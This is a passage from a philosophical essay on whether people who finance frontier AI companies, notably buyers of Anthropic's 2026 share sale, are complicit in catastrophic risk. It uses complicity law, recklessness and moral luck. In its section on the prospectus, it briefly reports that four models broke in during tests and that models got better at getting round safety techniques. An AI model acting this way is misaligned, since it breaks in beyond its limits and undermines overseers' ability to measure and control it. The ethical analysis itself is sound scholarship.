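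Accepting it has some drawbacks. We have to replace the idea that people are complicit only if they make a difference with a more complicated theory of causation or participation. Such a theory may implicate many people to a small degree, including anyone who puts $100 into a new share issue. We also have to accept that Lender's complicity depends on what Shooter decides to do after leaving the shop. Complicity is a relation to another person's wrong, so it isn't surprising that it depends on whether that person commits one. Lender also expected Shooter's decision, which makes this different from the dependence on luck that made suspended complicity unattractive, though the two may look alike.

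The account also can't explain what was wrong with selling a revolver that stays in its drawer. The inchoate account and the direct one both can, and the inchoate account seems better, because a seller who arms Shooter acts badly even if the shop next door would have done the same and Target is in no more danger. The drawback of combining the two accounts is that a single sale can involve two wrongs, one when Lender hands over the gun and another when Shooter uses it. This is compatible with Gardner's view that nobody can be both the killer and an accomplice in a single killing, because selling the gun and playing the game are separate wrongs.

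A simpler theory would drop complicity and keep only direct risk imposition. This is attractive if the aim is to decide where an investor's money will do the least damage, but it implies that when a crowd of eager investors jointly funds a danger, none of them has any part in it.

### If the company is only getting ready

Frontier AI companies may so far have imposed only a small risk of catastrophe while preparing to impose a much larger one. If so, their financiers are complicit in the small risk at most, because the companies could still decide not to impose the larger one. It is probably too early, then, to call an investor complicit in a 10% chance of extinction.

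The inchoate account still applies, because it concerns what the money is likely to pay for. An investor who finances a company's next data centre may be paying for medical research, a dangerous training run, or both. The more firmly the company says it can't stop while its rivals carry on, the harder it is for the investor to believe that the dangerous run won't happen. Investors would have a much better defence against the charge of complicity if the company had bound itself to stop at a certain point and could convince outsiders that it would.

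The direct account also applies while the company is still preparing, because the calculation that gave 0.8 expected deaths was about capital that made a future venture more likely. If the company later abandons the venture, the investor will still have made a catastrophe more likely for a time, just as Lender made harm more likely for a time by selling a revolver that Shooter never used.

If the company goes ahead, its earlier financiers can become complicit without doing anything more, just as Lender can be complicit while asleep when Shooter pulls the trigger. An investor who sold his shares years before the dangerous run would still have contributed to it if the run used chips he paid for. But there must be some limit. The people who bought Microsoft's shares when it went public in 1986 helped to build a company that has since invested billions in OpenAI, and it would be absurd to blame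 them for what OpenAI does, because they could not have foreseen it.

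## What must a financier know or intend?

Unlike Microsoft's first shareholders, people who bought new shares in Anthropic in November 2026 can't claim that they couldn't have foreseen the danger, because the company had warned them in writing that advanced AI might endanger humanity. But presumably none of them wanted anyone to be harmed, and many may not have believed the warning.

An ordinary accomplice can share the principal's aim, as a lookout does when he wants the robbery to succeed. But Shooter and the AI companies have no harmful aim to share, so we need to know what a financier must have in mind instead. He might have to want, know about, or just take a chance on the harm, the risk of harm, or the activity that carries the risk.

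### Wanting the venture to succeed

If accomplices had to want the harm, neither Lender nor any sane investor would be complicit. But Shooter doesn't want the harm either, and it is hard to see why a helper should need worse intentions than the person he helps. Requiring accomplices to want the risk isn't much better. Shooter might want it, since the risk makes the game thrilling, but Lender only wants the fee, and investors would happily take the same returns from a company that endangered nobody.

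Investors do want the activity, though. The American judge Learned Hand held in 1938 that accomplices must associate themselves with a venture and try to make it succeed. The defendant had sold forged banknotes to someone who resold them. Hand thought the defendant was not an accomplice to the final buyer's crime because he had no stake in the resale. By this test, a shareholder looks more like an accomplice than Lender does, because a shareholder usually makes money only if the company's plans go well, while Lender keeps the fee whether or not Shooter plays.

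The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), went through the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale and concluded that the core of the company's business plan is to have AI systems build better AI systems. He says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do this. Many of Anthropic's critics fear this process, and Hubinger worries about it too. If Mowshowitz is right, an investor who wants the plan to work wants Anthropic to do what would create the danger, even if he would prefer it to be safe.

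Wanting an activity to succeed can't be enough by itself to make someone complicit in the harm it causes. If you lend a friend your car for a trip to the seaside, you want her to get there, but that doesn't make you complicit if she speeds. Some American courts therefore also consider the helper's attitude to the harm. In 1987 the Connecticut Supreme Court upheld a man's conviction as an accomplice to criminally negligent homicide. The man, Foster, had caught someone he suspected of raping his girlfriend. He gave a friend a knife and told him to keep the suspect there while he fetched her, and the friend stabbed the suspect to death. Foster had not intended a killing, but he had meant to help his friend guard the suspect and had been careless about the risk of death.

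The Model Penal Code has a similar rule for crimes that involve a result such as death. A helper must mean to assist the conduct, but toward the result he needs only the mental state that the crime requires. Someone who helps with a reckless killing can be guilty if he too was reckless about death. Lawyers could argue about whether danger alone counts as a result, but the moral idea is easy to extend. A financier would be complicit in a company's recklessness if he meant to help with its work and was himself reckless about the danger.

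This rule fits shareholders better than it fits Lender, who may not care whether the game takes place and so might again go free. Most people will think knowing what the revolver was for should have been enough.

### Knowing, suspecting and never asking

The man who supplied the Columbine killers is a harder case, because he apparently didn't know their plans. Busby takes the example from the legal scholar Robert Weisberg. The supplier had met the killers at a gun show some months earlier. Weisberg thought he had at worst shown "recklessness, not knowledge" about what they would do, and prosecutors never charged him with complicity in the murders.

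Weisberg's distinction is clear when the principal commits murder, since the supplier either knew that a murder was coming or didn't. It is much less clear when the principal's wrong is taking a risk, because someone who is reckless about a death knows that it might happen. The same state of mind is therefore both recklessness about the death and knowledge of the danger. Lender knew only that Target might die, but that was all Lender needed to know if the wrong was endangering her.

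Busby would still call Lender less complicit than someone who wanted Target to be in danger. He suggests that people are most complicit in a risk if they intend to contribute to it, and less so if they only know that they are contributing. He illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Michael Bratman, in which one bomber destroys a school to terrorise the population, and another destroys a factory, knowing that the school next door will be hit too.

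What if Lender isn't sure that there will be a bullet? Suppose Shooter says that she is going to spin the cylinder and fire at Target as a joke, and Lender thinks there is a 30% chance that she will put a round in first. As far as Lender can tell, the chance that the joke will kill Target is

0.3 × 1/6 = 5%.

Suspecting a large risk is much like knowing about a smaller one. Lender did not know that the gun would be loaded, but did know that Target might die.

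Lender might also never ask about the bullet. In a 2011 case over a deep fryer patent, the US Supreme Court treated wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. People are wilfully blind if they believe that something is very probably true and deliberately avoid finding out. A Lender who avoids asking for fear of the answer may fit this description, but one who never thinks to ask does not. Lepora and Goodin would probably find both complicit, because they count culpable ignorance as knowledge, and anyone should ask about ammunition before supplying a revolver for such a joke.

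The table assumes that Shooter does load one round, and that Lender wants the fee and doesn't care whether she plays.

| What Lender thinks | Purpose | Knowledge | Recklessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows there will be a round | Not complicit | Complicit | Complicit |
| Suspects there will be a round | Not complicit | Complicit if knowing of a smaller risk is enough | Complicit |
| Avoids asking, for fear of the answer | Not complicit | Complicit if wilful blindness counts as knowledge | Complicit |
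| Never thinks of asking | Not complicit | Not complicit, unless culpable ignorance counts as knowledge | Not complicit, but careless |

Courts have sometimes let off helpers who took a risk. In 1961 the Michigan Supreme Court set aside the manslaughter conviction of a man who had lent his car to someone he knew was drunk. The borrower crashed, killing himself and another person, while the owner was in bed. One reason for caution about punishing such helpers is that people who sell kitchen knives also know that a customer may eventually stab somebody. But these sellers aren't reckless, because the risk is small and people need knives. Giving a revolver to someone who says she will fire it at a sleeping woman is reckless, even if she promises to leave it unloaded.

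The best standard for moral complicity is therefore probably awareness of a serious, unjustified danger, with wilful blindness counting as awareness. It doesn't matter much whether we call this knowledge or recklessness. An investor can deny that he met the standard by saying that he didn't believe in the danger or that he thought it was justified.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. About 90 of its roughly 300 pages describe risks, and one sentence about humanity received most of the attention. According to that sentence, as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers don't build and run them with appropriate safeguards, oversight and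 security measures. The danger would be greatest if someone misused, copied or weaponised the systems, or let them act with a high degree of autonomy. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes a shorter wording from an amended prospectus, in which such systems could pose these risks to society "if not developed and deployed responsibly".

Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) points out that Anthropic did not write that its AI will end humanity. The warning's conditions matter because an investor who thought the company had appropriate safeguards could accept the whole warning without believing that he was funding a danger.

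He would have had to skip some other passages, however. ABC News reports that Anthropic also called its safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour incomplete and admitted that they had not always worked. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company warned that its models' capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. The company also disclosed break-ins by four of its models during tests, but found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, which may make it harder for Anthropic to measure how well aligned they are. Anyone who read all this knew that the company was unsure whether it could meet the conditions in its warning.

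A buyer might still have taken the warning for a formality. Ortutay (2026) explains in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that companies must disclose risks before they sell shares to the public. Lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) warn in *Unmitigated?* that a company may disclose a risk to appear compliant, without doing much about it. They examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, before Anthropic was listed. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged that AI might become misaligned. So people who own shares in other AI developers may have had much less warning than Anthropic's investors.

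Despite the warnings, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each. NPR reports that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion and that a separate private sale raised another $26 billion. The previous record was the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). People who bought in these sales supplied new capital, unlike those who bought from other shareholders once trading began on 19 November.

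### Being told is not believing

Securities lawyers care mainly about whether buyers received a warning, but complicity depends on what the buyers thought of it. The best evidence about investors' attitudes is thin and predates the prospectus. In the week that Coxon resigned, reporters for Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* asked a few analysts and investors about the insiders' fears.

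Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the ratings agency S&P, said that investors don't care about an AI apocalypse and that the question doesn't generally come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said investors were more interested in revenue. If anything, the danger helped the companies, since governments and businesses would have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, found it telling that Anthropic's own founder had put a number on the danger. But he was far more worried about an ordinary failure, like the faulty update that wiped out much of the market value of the security company CrowdStrike. The investor Paul Kedrosky said that opinions were "all over the map", and that some people feared the talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in Anthropic.

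These answers don't show whether investors believe in the danger. An investor who thought extinction was quite likely would still have no financial reason to avoid Anthropic, because if everybody dies, it makes no difference whether he owned its shares or government bonds. Axios similarly says that existential risk is hard to hedge. The high share price is evidence that buyers expect the company to be profitable if they survive, not that they think it is safe.

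Many investors probably do think the insiders are wrong, but that may not be enough to clear them. Suppose an investor gives the insiders only a 10% chance of being right about the danger, and thinks that if they are, there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone. He can honestly say that he doesn't believe them. By his own estimate, though, the chance of extinction from this source is

0.1 × 0.2 = 2%,

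which is twice the risk that the taxi driver offered his passengers. To deny that he knew of a serious danger, an investor must think that it is negligible, not just that it probably won't happen. Some people sincerely do think so, and a few have thought hard about it. If they are wrong but reasonable, they are at most contributing innocently to somebody else's wrong. A buyer who heard the warnings and avoided thinking about them doesn't have this defence.

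Others may believe in the danger and think it is justified. If they are mistaken, it matters what kind of mistake they are making. At the opening of trading, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems were safe, and not to give in to business or political pressure. An investor who believes this promise thinks he is funding a company that would stop in time. If it doesn't, he has made a factual mistake, which may excuse him if he had good grounds for his belief. But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow frontier development by itself and wants the whole industry to do so, which is a reason to doubt the promise. Legal experts also told NPR that the company might find it harder to delay a risky model when a delay could lower its share price.

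Suppose instead that an investor expects no such restraint, but thinks a company may gamble with everyone's lives if the prize is large enough. He has made no mistake about the facts. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend is reckless even if he thinks being late for a party justifies it, and most lawyers would not require him to see that it doesn't. Philosophers disagree about whether moral mistakes can excuse people. Gideon Rosen thinks they can if the person isn't to blame for them, while Elizabeth Harman thinks they generally can't. But even on Rosen's view, an investor has no excuse if he never considered whether the people at risk had any say.

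### Investing to make AI safer

A few investors put money into AI companies although, or even because, they are worried about AI. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, invested in Anthropic's first funding round and gives large sums to research on AI safety. Critics often ask him why he invests in something he fears. He describes his policy as, roughly, to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on safety, and he asks anyone proposing a better one to consider these points:

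- Prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. If he and other worried investors had stayed out, venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the start.
- He can give away more if he is richer.
- His donations are needed more if AI advances quickly.

The third point makes the policy a kind of insurance, since an investment in AI will presumably pay best in the same circumstances. Tallinn admits that it is often unclear whether an attempt to help will do more good than harm, and that shares he can't sell are of little use to charities if the danger arrives soon. He also thinks his critics have a fair point if the question is what policy people like him should follow, rather than what he alone should do. Each worried investor may be replaceable, but if they had all refused to invest, Anthropic might have found it harder to start. Tallinn doubts even that, though he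 thinks their support may have helped it recruit staff.

Tallinn's motive doesn't remove his complicity, assuming there is a wrong to be complicit in. Suppose Lender sells Shooter the revolver and spends the fee on a steel headboard for Target. Lender has still armed Shooter, knowing what she would do with the gun. Likewise, Tallinn knew what worried people about AI companies, probably better than anyone who bought Anthropic's shares in 2026. His plan also depends on the company doing well, because otherwise there will be no proceeds to spend.

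A good motive could justify what he did, though, and not only excuse it. An excuse admits that someone shouldn't have acted as he did, while a justification denies it. A bank teller might have an excuse if she opened the vault because she wrongly thought the robber's gun was real. But if the headboard protects Target better than refusing the sale would have, and there was no safer way to protect her, Lender did the right thing despite being complicit. Tallinn is claiming a justification of this kind. If he turns out to have misjudged the evidence, his motive can still reduce his blame, because he doesn't share the aim of making money for its own sake.

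An investor who only wanted a good return can't use this defence. He may be right that venture capitalists would have replaced his money, but like Gardner's arms dealer, he didn't act for that reason. This also answers the complaint that basing complicity on knowledge seems to punish people for thinking about the danger. Tallinn is more clearly complicit than somebody who bought the shares without considering it, but he is also much better placed to justify what he did.

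Wei Dai, a computer scientist who also worries about extinction, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic. He didn't want to signal approval of its plans or its views on safety, and he didn't want to be personally involved in activities he thought increased the risk. These reasons don't depend on whether his refusal would have slowed Anthropic down. Tallinn says that the worry about signalling approval made him hesitate too, but that he can't see that the world would obviously be better if he had declined.

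Dai also feared that owning the shares would bias him in the company's favour. This weakens any investor's defence that he thought the risk was small or justified, because owning the shares gives him a motive to think so. Many of the people best placed to judge the danger have the same motive. According to NPR, Anthropic's 5,300 employees own shares worth an estimated $232 billion.

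## If catastrophe never happens, is anyone less to blame?

Suppose an investor knew that an AI company might get everybody killed, had no good reason to help it run that risk, and bought its new shares because he expected to make money. Fifty years later, no catastrophe has happened and his grandchildren are rich. Many people will feel that he is less to blame than if the company had killed a billion people, even though he would have made the same investment for the same reasons in either case.

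### Two drunk drivers

Two people leave a party equally drunk and drive home along the same road. Each loses control on the same bend and mounts the pavement. The first driver finds it empty. A few minutes later, the second driver kills a man walking his dog. Most of us blame the second driver far more than the first, although neither controlled when the man went for his walk.

Whether blame should depend on the outcome is a question about moral luck. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), moral luck occurs when we can correctly judge someone even though a significant part of what we judge her for depends on things beyond her control. This conflicts with the control principle, the principle that we may judge people only to the extent that what we judge them for is under their control. The principle implies that we shouldn't judge two people differently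 if they differ only in ways that neither controls. In some cases it seems obviously right. If a woman treads on your toes because somebody pushed her, you stop blaming her as soon as you find out.

Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made the conflict famous in two articles in the 1970s. Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, begins with Kant, who thought that a good will would sparkle like a jewel even if it never achieved anything. Nagel supposes that Kant would also have thought a bad will just as bad if it never achieved its aims. But luck affects much more than outcomes. A man who collaborated with the Nazis might have led an exemplary life if his employer had sent him to Argentina in 1929, and nobody chooses the genes and upbringing that make them brave or cowardly. Nagel thought that if we took away everything that depends on luck, the area of genuine agency would shrink "to an extensionless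 point", leaving nothing to judge. He doubted that the problem had a solution.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*, Williams concluded instead that we must accept either that moral value is sometimes a matter of luck or that it isn't the supreme kind of value. Most later writers have looked for a less drastic answer, and they disagree mainly about the second driver.

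### Does the death make her worse?

Adam Smith thought all praise and blame must ultimately depend on what people intend. On this view the drivers are equally to blame, and we only need to explain why they don't seem so. One possible reason is that we rarely know exactly how careless someone was, so we treat the outcome as evidence. Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery found some support for this in experiments described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. When people compared two stories that differed only in the outcome, they tended to blame both agents equally. People who read only one story blamed the agent more if it ended badly, but almost entirely because they thought he had been more negligent.

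David Enoch points out that we already judge some decisions without looking at how they turned out. If a basketball coach gives the last shot to her best player, she made the right choice even if he misses. Likewise, a fund manager who bets his clients' savings on roulette has managed their money badly even if he wins.

It would be strange, though, to tell the dead man's family that the second driver isn't responsible for his death. Michael Zimmerman avoids this by distinguishing the scope of responsibility from its degree. The second driver is to blame for more things than the first, because she is to blame for a death, but her degree of blame is the same. *A Modal Solution to the Problem of Moral Luck* reaches a similar conclusion about two men who shoot at a target while knowing that two young girls are playing nearby. One girl steps out of the bushes and a bullet kills her. Only one man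 has killed anybody, but both took the same risk, and they are equally to blame.

Other philosophers think the death does make the second driver more to blame. Michael Moore observes that we resent people more when they do harm, and feel guiltier when we do it ourselves. He thinks the best explanation is that people who do harm are more to blame. He also doubts that ordinary people accept the control principle. When we excuse someone because of luck, we usually mean that something freakish happened, like a hurricane blowing a bullet off course, and a pedestrian on a pavement is not freakish. Tiffany adds that how much blame people deserve depends on how wrong their act was as well as how responsible they were for it, and that killing is worse than endangering.

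The best argument on this side applies specifically to recklessness. In *Criminal Culpability and Moral Luck*, Lamond points out that a reckless person knows she may end up doing something worse than taking a risk, and goes ahead anyway. She "rolls the dice, knowing what the stakes are", so she isn't a spectator of her own luck. If she were no more to blame for killing than for endangering, she could console herself beforehand with the thought that a death would make her no guiltier, a thought Lamond finds very odd.

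The idea that the two drivers are equally to blame is odd, but it comforts only someone who assumes that taking the risk isn't very bad. If they are equally to blame, perhaps the driver who kills no one is as bad as we take the driver who kills to be. She could then tell herself only that a death wouldn't make her any worse than she already is. This is also hard to accept, because many people have driven when they shouldn't have, and few of them think they are morally on a par with killers.

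### Why punish killers more?

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart asked why judges should punish a criminal less because the harm he intended happened not to occur, if he is just as dangerous and wicked. American law mostly punishes attempted murder less than murder, though the Model Penal Code prescribes the same punishment for some attempts as for the completed crimes. The gap is wider for recklessness. The shooter would face at most a year in jail, while the Pennsylvania teenager was convicted of murder.

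The criminal lawyer Andrew Simester defends a position close to Zimmerman's. As Lamond explains it, Simester thinks the law should keep separate names for murder and attempted murder, since killing someone is a worse wrong than trying to. But he would give both offenders the same sentence, because he thinks their blameworthiness depends only on how badly they responded to the reasons against what they did, and that doesn't change after they have acted. He doesn't rely on the control principle, which he thinks rests on a confusion between having no control over an outcome and having less than total control. A man who aims a gun and fires has plenty of control over whether his victim dies.

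The legal theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan use an example to argue that the outcome doesn't affect blame. A gang straps a kidnapped man in front of a rifle loaded with nineteen blanks and one live round, in an unknown order. Twenty new recruits pull the trigger once each, and the man dies. It seems absurd to say that whichever recruit fired the live round is worse than the others. Lamond replies that all twenty joined an enterprise that was practically certain to kill, so they share responsibility for the death.

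That reply wouldn't work if the recruits had nothing to do with one another. Suppose six strangers in six different towns each play Shooter's game on a sleeping housemate, and one of the housemates dies. The stranger who killed her housemate has done something terrible that the others haven't, and the victim's parents will hate her for it. But the death gives us no reason to think she cared less about another person's life than the other five did. Zimmerman's distinction handles this case well, and it is probably the best account of recklessness available.

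On any of these views, Shooter is to blame. Adam Smith would think her exactly as bad as if Target had died. Zimmerman and Simester would agree about the degree of blame, but would add that she is to blame only for endangering Target. Moore and Lamond think a bad outcome increases blame that already exists, so they would say Shooter is less to blame because the chamber was empty, but still to blame. Luck could clear her completely only if endangering people were never wrong.

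### Is a bigger risk worse?

If the outcome doesn't determine how much to blame reckless people, perhaps the size of the risk does. Placani and Broadhead (2021) examine this idea in *Risk and Blameworthiness by Degree*. In their example, Rob fires at Anne with a ten-chamber pistol that holds either one bullet or five. If her death counts as a loss of 100, the expected loss is 10 with one bullet and 50 with five, so he seems more to blame when there are five.

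Placani and Broadhead's first difficulty is that the size of a risk depends on how one classifies the victim. John holds a knife to the throat of Mary, who is 34, has haemophilia and is trained in jujitsu. The chance that he will injure her is high for a haemophiliac, lower for a woman of 34 and lower still for an expert in jujitsu, but it would be absurd for his blame to depend on which class we choose. They suggest using the risk that John believes he is imposing, or the risk that a reasonable person in his position would believe he was imposing. We would have to do much the same with AI, because we have no statistics from which to calculate the risk that superintelligence will kill everybody.

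On this view, an investor who believes in a 1% chance of catastrophe is less to blame than one who believes in a 20% chance, even if the first is optimistic mainly because he owns the shares. That result is awkward, but Placani and Broadhead also allow us to blame people for how they formed their beliefs. Optimism doesn't fully excuse someone who ignored good evidence because it was bad for his portfolio.

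The second difficulty is about people who want the harm. Devin has decided to blind his husband by putting a chemical in his contact lens solution. In one version, the only chemical he can find has a 10% chance of working, and in the other he finds one with a 60% chance. Placani and Broadhead argue that he is equally to blame in both, since he made the same decision and only luck determined which chemical he could find. They admit that people who accept moral luck can resist this conclusion.

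Their argument doesn't apply to Shooter. Devin would always prefer the stronger chemical, because he wants his husband to go blind, but a higher chance of killing Target doesn't help Shooter get anything she wants, except perhaps a bigger thrill. If she could have used a six-chamber revolver but chose one with twelve chambers to make the game safer, she showed at least a little concern for Target. So the size of the risk does seem to matter for reckless people when they could choose it. The same applies to financiers, few of whom want a catastrophe.

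### Lender depends on Shooter and on the cylinder

After the sale, Shooter first has to decide whether to play. If she does, the cylinder determines whether Target dies. Lender controls neither. Suppose again that Shooter is 60% likely to play and that the game has a one-in-six chance of killing Target. The same sale could then leave Lender with three very different things to answer for:

- There is a 40% chance that Shooter never plays, and Lender has only made a reckless sale.
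- There is a 50% chance (0.6 × 5/6) that she plays and the chamber is empty, which makes Lender complicit in endangering Target.
- There is a 10% chance (0.6 × 1/6) that Target dies, which makes Lender complicit in killing her.

Story (2019), in *Interpersonal Moral Luck and Normative Entanglement*, describes someone in a similar position. Robin agrees to leave her car near a bank so that her friends can escape in it after a robbery, then goes to the countryside, where they can't reach her. She can't control whether they go ahead or, if they do, how much distress the robbery causes people with savings in the bank. If they lose their nerve, there is no robbery for her to share responsibility for.

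Story thinks Robin's dependence on her friends is a special kind of luck. A gust of wind can cause someone to kill, but the wind isn't responsible for anything. Robin's friends are responsible for what they do, and she becomes responsible for a robbery because they are. Story assumes, against Zimmerman, that Robin is more to blame if the robbery takes place.

Another of Story's examples is closer to finance, because the secondary agent doesn't want the wrong to happen. Marianne brings Willoughby, whom she knows to be a scoundrel, to her friend Elinor's party, and he steals some of Elinor's electronics. Story thinks Marianne is more to blame than she would have been if Willoughby had behaved himself, and that Elinor might reasonably ask her to pay. One could also say that Marianne was just as thoughtless either way and that the theft only added to what she is responsible for, in which case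 Elinor could still ask her to pay.

The same is true of Lender. We can say Lender becomes an accomplice only if Shooter plays, without saying that Shooter's playing makes Lender a worse person. Complicity would then concern the scope of Lender's responsibility.

The distinction between scope and degree may also affect how we think about the size of a contribution. If Kaiserman is right, a financier the company could easily have replaced contributed less to what it did. Matt Talbert, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, doubts that such facts affect how blameworthy anyone is. Suppose two assassins shoot the same man. Theories of causation differ on whether each contributes more to his death when both bullets were needed or when either would have been enough, but learning about these theories doesn't change anyone's opinion of the assassins. If Talbert is right,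 the size of a financier's contribution to a dangerous project may affect how much of the harm he should help to repair, but not how blameworthy he is.

Lender has some recourse against Shooter. Story argues that when one person's moral standing depends on what another does, the first is usually entitled to demand that the second behave. Willoughby, for example, owes it to Marianne as well as to Elinor not to steal. Such a demand would sound hypocritical from someone who had just sold Shooter a gun, but making it would be better than staying silent. An investor can likewise object that a company's recklessness would make him an accomplice. Story also thinks the moral risk of working for a shady corporation is a reason not to join it, and the same reason applies to funding one.

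### Four financiers

Four financiers each offer an AI company $1 billion for new shares. Each wants a profit and thinks the system the company plans to build has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe.

- Outbid loses out to a richer investor and puts his billion into supermarkets.
- Shelved gets the shares, but his company can't find enough electricity and never builds the system.
- Lucky's company builds it, and no harm results.
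- Unlucky's company builds it, and it kills a billion people.

In the table, "equal" means as much to blame as the other three.

| Financier | What he has to answer for | Blame if luck can't add to it | Blame if luck can add to it at every stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbid | Trying to fund a likely wrong | Equal | Least |
| Shelved | Funding a likely wrong | Equal | Perhaps a little more |
| Lucky | Complicity in endangering the public | Equal | More |
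| Unlucky | Complicity in a billion deaths | Equal | Most |

Robert Hartman offers an argument for the last column. Three people each plan a murder and have one chance to carry it out. Sneezy sneezes and never pulls the trigger, Off-Target fires but hits a passing bird, and Bulls-Eye kills her victim. Hartman thinks Sneezy is less to blame than Off-Target, although they differ only in luck. Since Off-Target differs from Bulls-Eye in much the same way, she is probably less to blame than Bulls-Eye. By the same reasoning, if Outbid is less to blame than Shelved, Lucky is probably less to blame than Unlucky.

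But as Dana Nelkin has pointed out, Sneezy isn't obviously any better than Off-Target. Outbid isn't obviously any better than Shelved either, since he made the offer and would have paid. A fifth investor, who would have made the same offer but never heard of the company, is a better candidate for someone kept innocent by luck. In *Accepting Moral Luck*, Hartman discusses a similar pair of corrupt judges who would both take a bribe, though only one gets the chance.

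Zimmerman would blame both judges equally. He thinks people can be to blame for what they would freely have done in other circumstances, even if they have done nothing wrong. Hartman replies with the story of Charles, who likes gambling but has never been reckless. If Charles lost his job, he would bet the family's savings at a casino. He doesn't lose it, but an angel tells his wife what he would have done, and she blames him for it. Charles would find this bewildering, because he thinks such gambling is wrong and has never planned to do it. Hartman takes blame to be a kind of protest, and he finds nothing in Charles to protest against.

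This seems right about Charles, and about the fifth investor too, unless he already has a policy of funding anything profitable. It doesn't help Outbid, whose offer people could reasonably protest against. We can therefore keep Zimmerman's view of outcomes without blaming people, as he does, for offers they never made. Hartman and others think this compromise is unstable, and that anyone who accepts luck in people's opportunities should also accept it in outcomes. But blaming someone requires something he did or thought, and all four financiers meet that condition.

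Real financiers wouldn't be as alike as these four. Lucky had years to watch his company get closer to building the system. He could have complained, sold his shares or warned the public, but he didn't. Outbid might have done all these things if he had owned the shares, but we will never know. We would therefore have more evidence against Lucky, and might be right to think worse of him. But we would be blaming him for failing to act when he had the chance, and that blame wouldn't depend on whether the system turned out to be harmless.

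The four also owe different things. In *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, Adams (2014) argues that when a risk turns out badly, the outcome belongs to the people who took the risk, even if they did nothing wrong. A driver who hits a pedestrian through no fault of his own must still stop and help. If people without fault have such duties, Unlucky certainly does. He should spend whatever he has on the survivors, whereas Lucky has no survivors to help.

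### If nobody is left to do the blaming

Now suppose Unlucky's company kills everyone, including Unlucky. Someone might use this case to argue that blame can't depend on outcomes:

1. After human extinction, nobody is left to give or receive blame.
2. So if we don't blame people until the harm occurs, we will never blame anyone for causing extinction.
3. It can't be right to have a practice that lets people off for the worst thing they could possibly do.
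4. So blame doesn't depend on whether the harm occurs.

The argument rests on a confusion between being blamed and being blameworthy. Suppose two people are alone at an Antarctic research station. One poisons the other for his rations and dies in a blizzard the next day, and nobody ever learns what happened. The poisoner is to blame for a murder, although nobody blames him. Moore could likewise say that Unlucky would be more blameworthy than anyone in history, even if nobody were left to assign blame.

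Hill (2022) argues in *Pandemic Rule-Breakers, Moral Luck, and Blaming the Blameworthy* that what matters to moral luck is whether someone is blameworthy, regardless of whether people blame them, since people often blame those who don't deserve it and fail to blame those who do. Hartman accepts this distinction, but thinks that if it would be wrong to blame someone, this is some evidence that the person isn't blameworthy. But if nobody blames Unlucky because everybody is dead, the lack of blame isn't evidence about whether Unlucky is blameworthy.

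Philosophers like Moore and Lamond don't have to wait for the harm either. They think Unlucky is already to blame when he knowingly funds the danger, and that the deaths would add to his blame. Suspended complicity is the only view that requires waiting for the harm.

We tend to go easy on careless people who were lucky. Henning Jensen thinks careless drivers are equally culpable whether or not they hit anyone, but that we have practical reasons to be gentler with those who don't. Everybody takes some risks, and nobody could meet a standard that punished every risk severely. The drivers who do cause harm face punishment or have to pay compensation. This arrangement is tolerable for ordinary risks because some of the people who take them will face the full consequences.

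Extinction would leave no one to assign blame, so anyone who is ever blamed for risking it will have been lucky so far. If luck reduces blame, it does so for all of them. Simester offers another reason for restraint: an actual injury is a rough sign that somebody took a serious risk, so the criminal law can often wait for one. With extinction, that sign would come too late. Jensen's point about ordinary life also has less force here, because people can manage without funding projects that they think might kill everyone.

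So we should probably be less forgiving towards people who get away with risking extinction than towards careless drivers who get home safely. This claim is about how we ought to treat people, and it is compatible with any of the views about how blameworthy they are. It also assumes that the people who risked extinction took a serious risk, which nobody can establish just by imagining the catastrophe.

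### What should Lucky feel?

Williams wrote about a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We expect the driver to feel what Williams called agent-regret, which a bystander wouldn't feel. It includes the thought that it would have been much better if he had acted differently, and often a wish to make amends. It doesn't imply guilt, and we would try to comfort him.

Lucky's position is almost the reverse, since he was at fault and nobody died. He resembles Linda in an example by Roger Crisp that Hill discusses. Linda and Ulla each break a pandemic lockdown to visit their fathers in care homes, and both unknowingly carry the virus. Linda infects nobody, but Ulla infects her father, the virus spreads, and several people die. Crisp thinks both should feel guilty for putting lives at risk. He thinks Ulla can also greatly regret the deaths but needn't feel guilty about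 them, just as a careful driver who hits a toddler needn't feel guilty. Hill calls this comparison outrageous, because the careful driver did nothing wrong and Ulla did.

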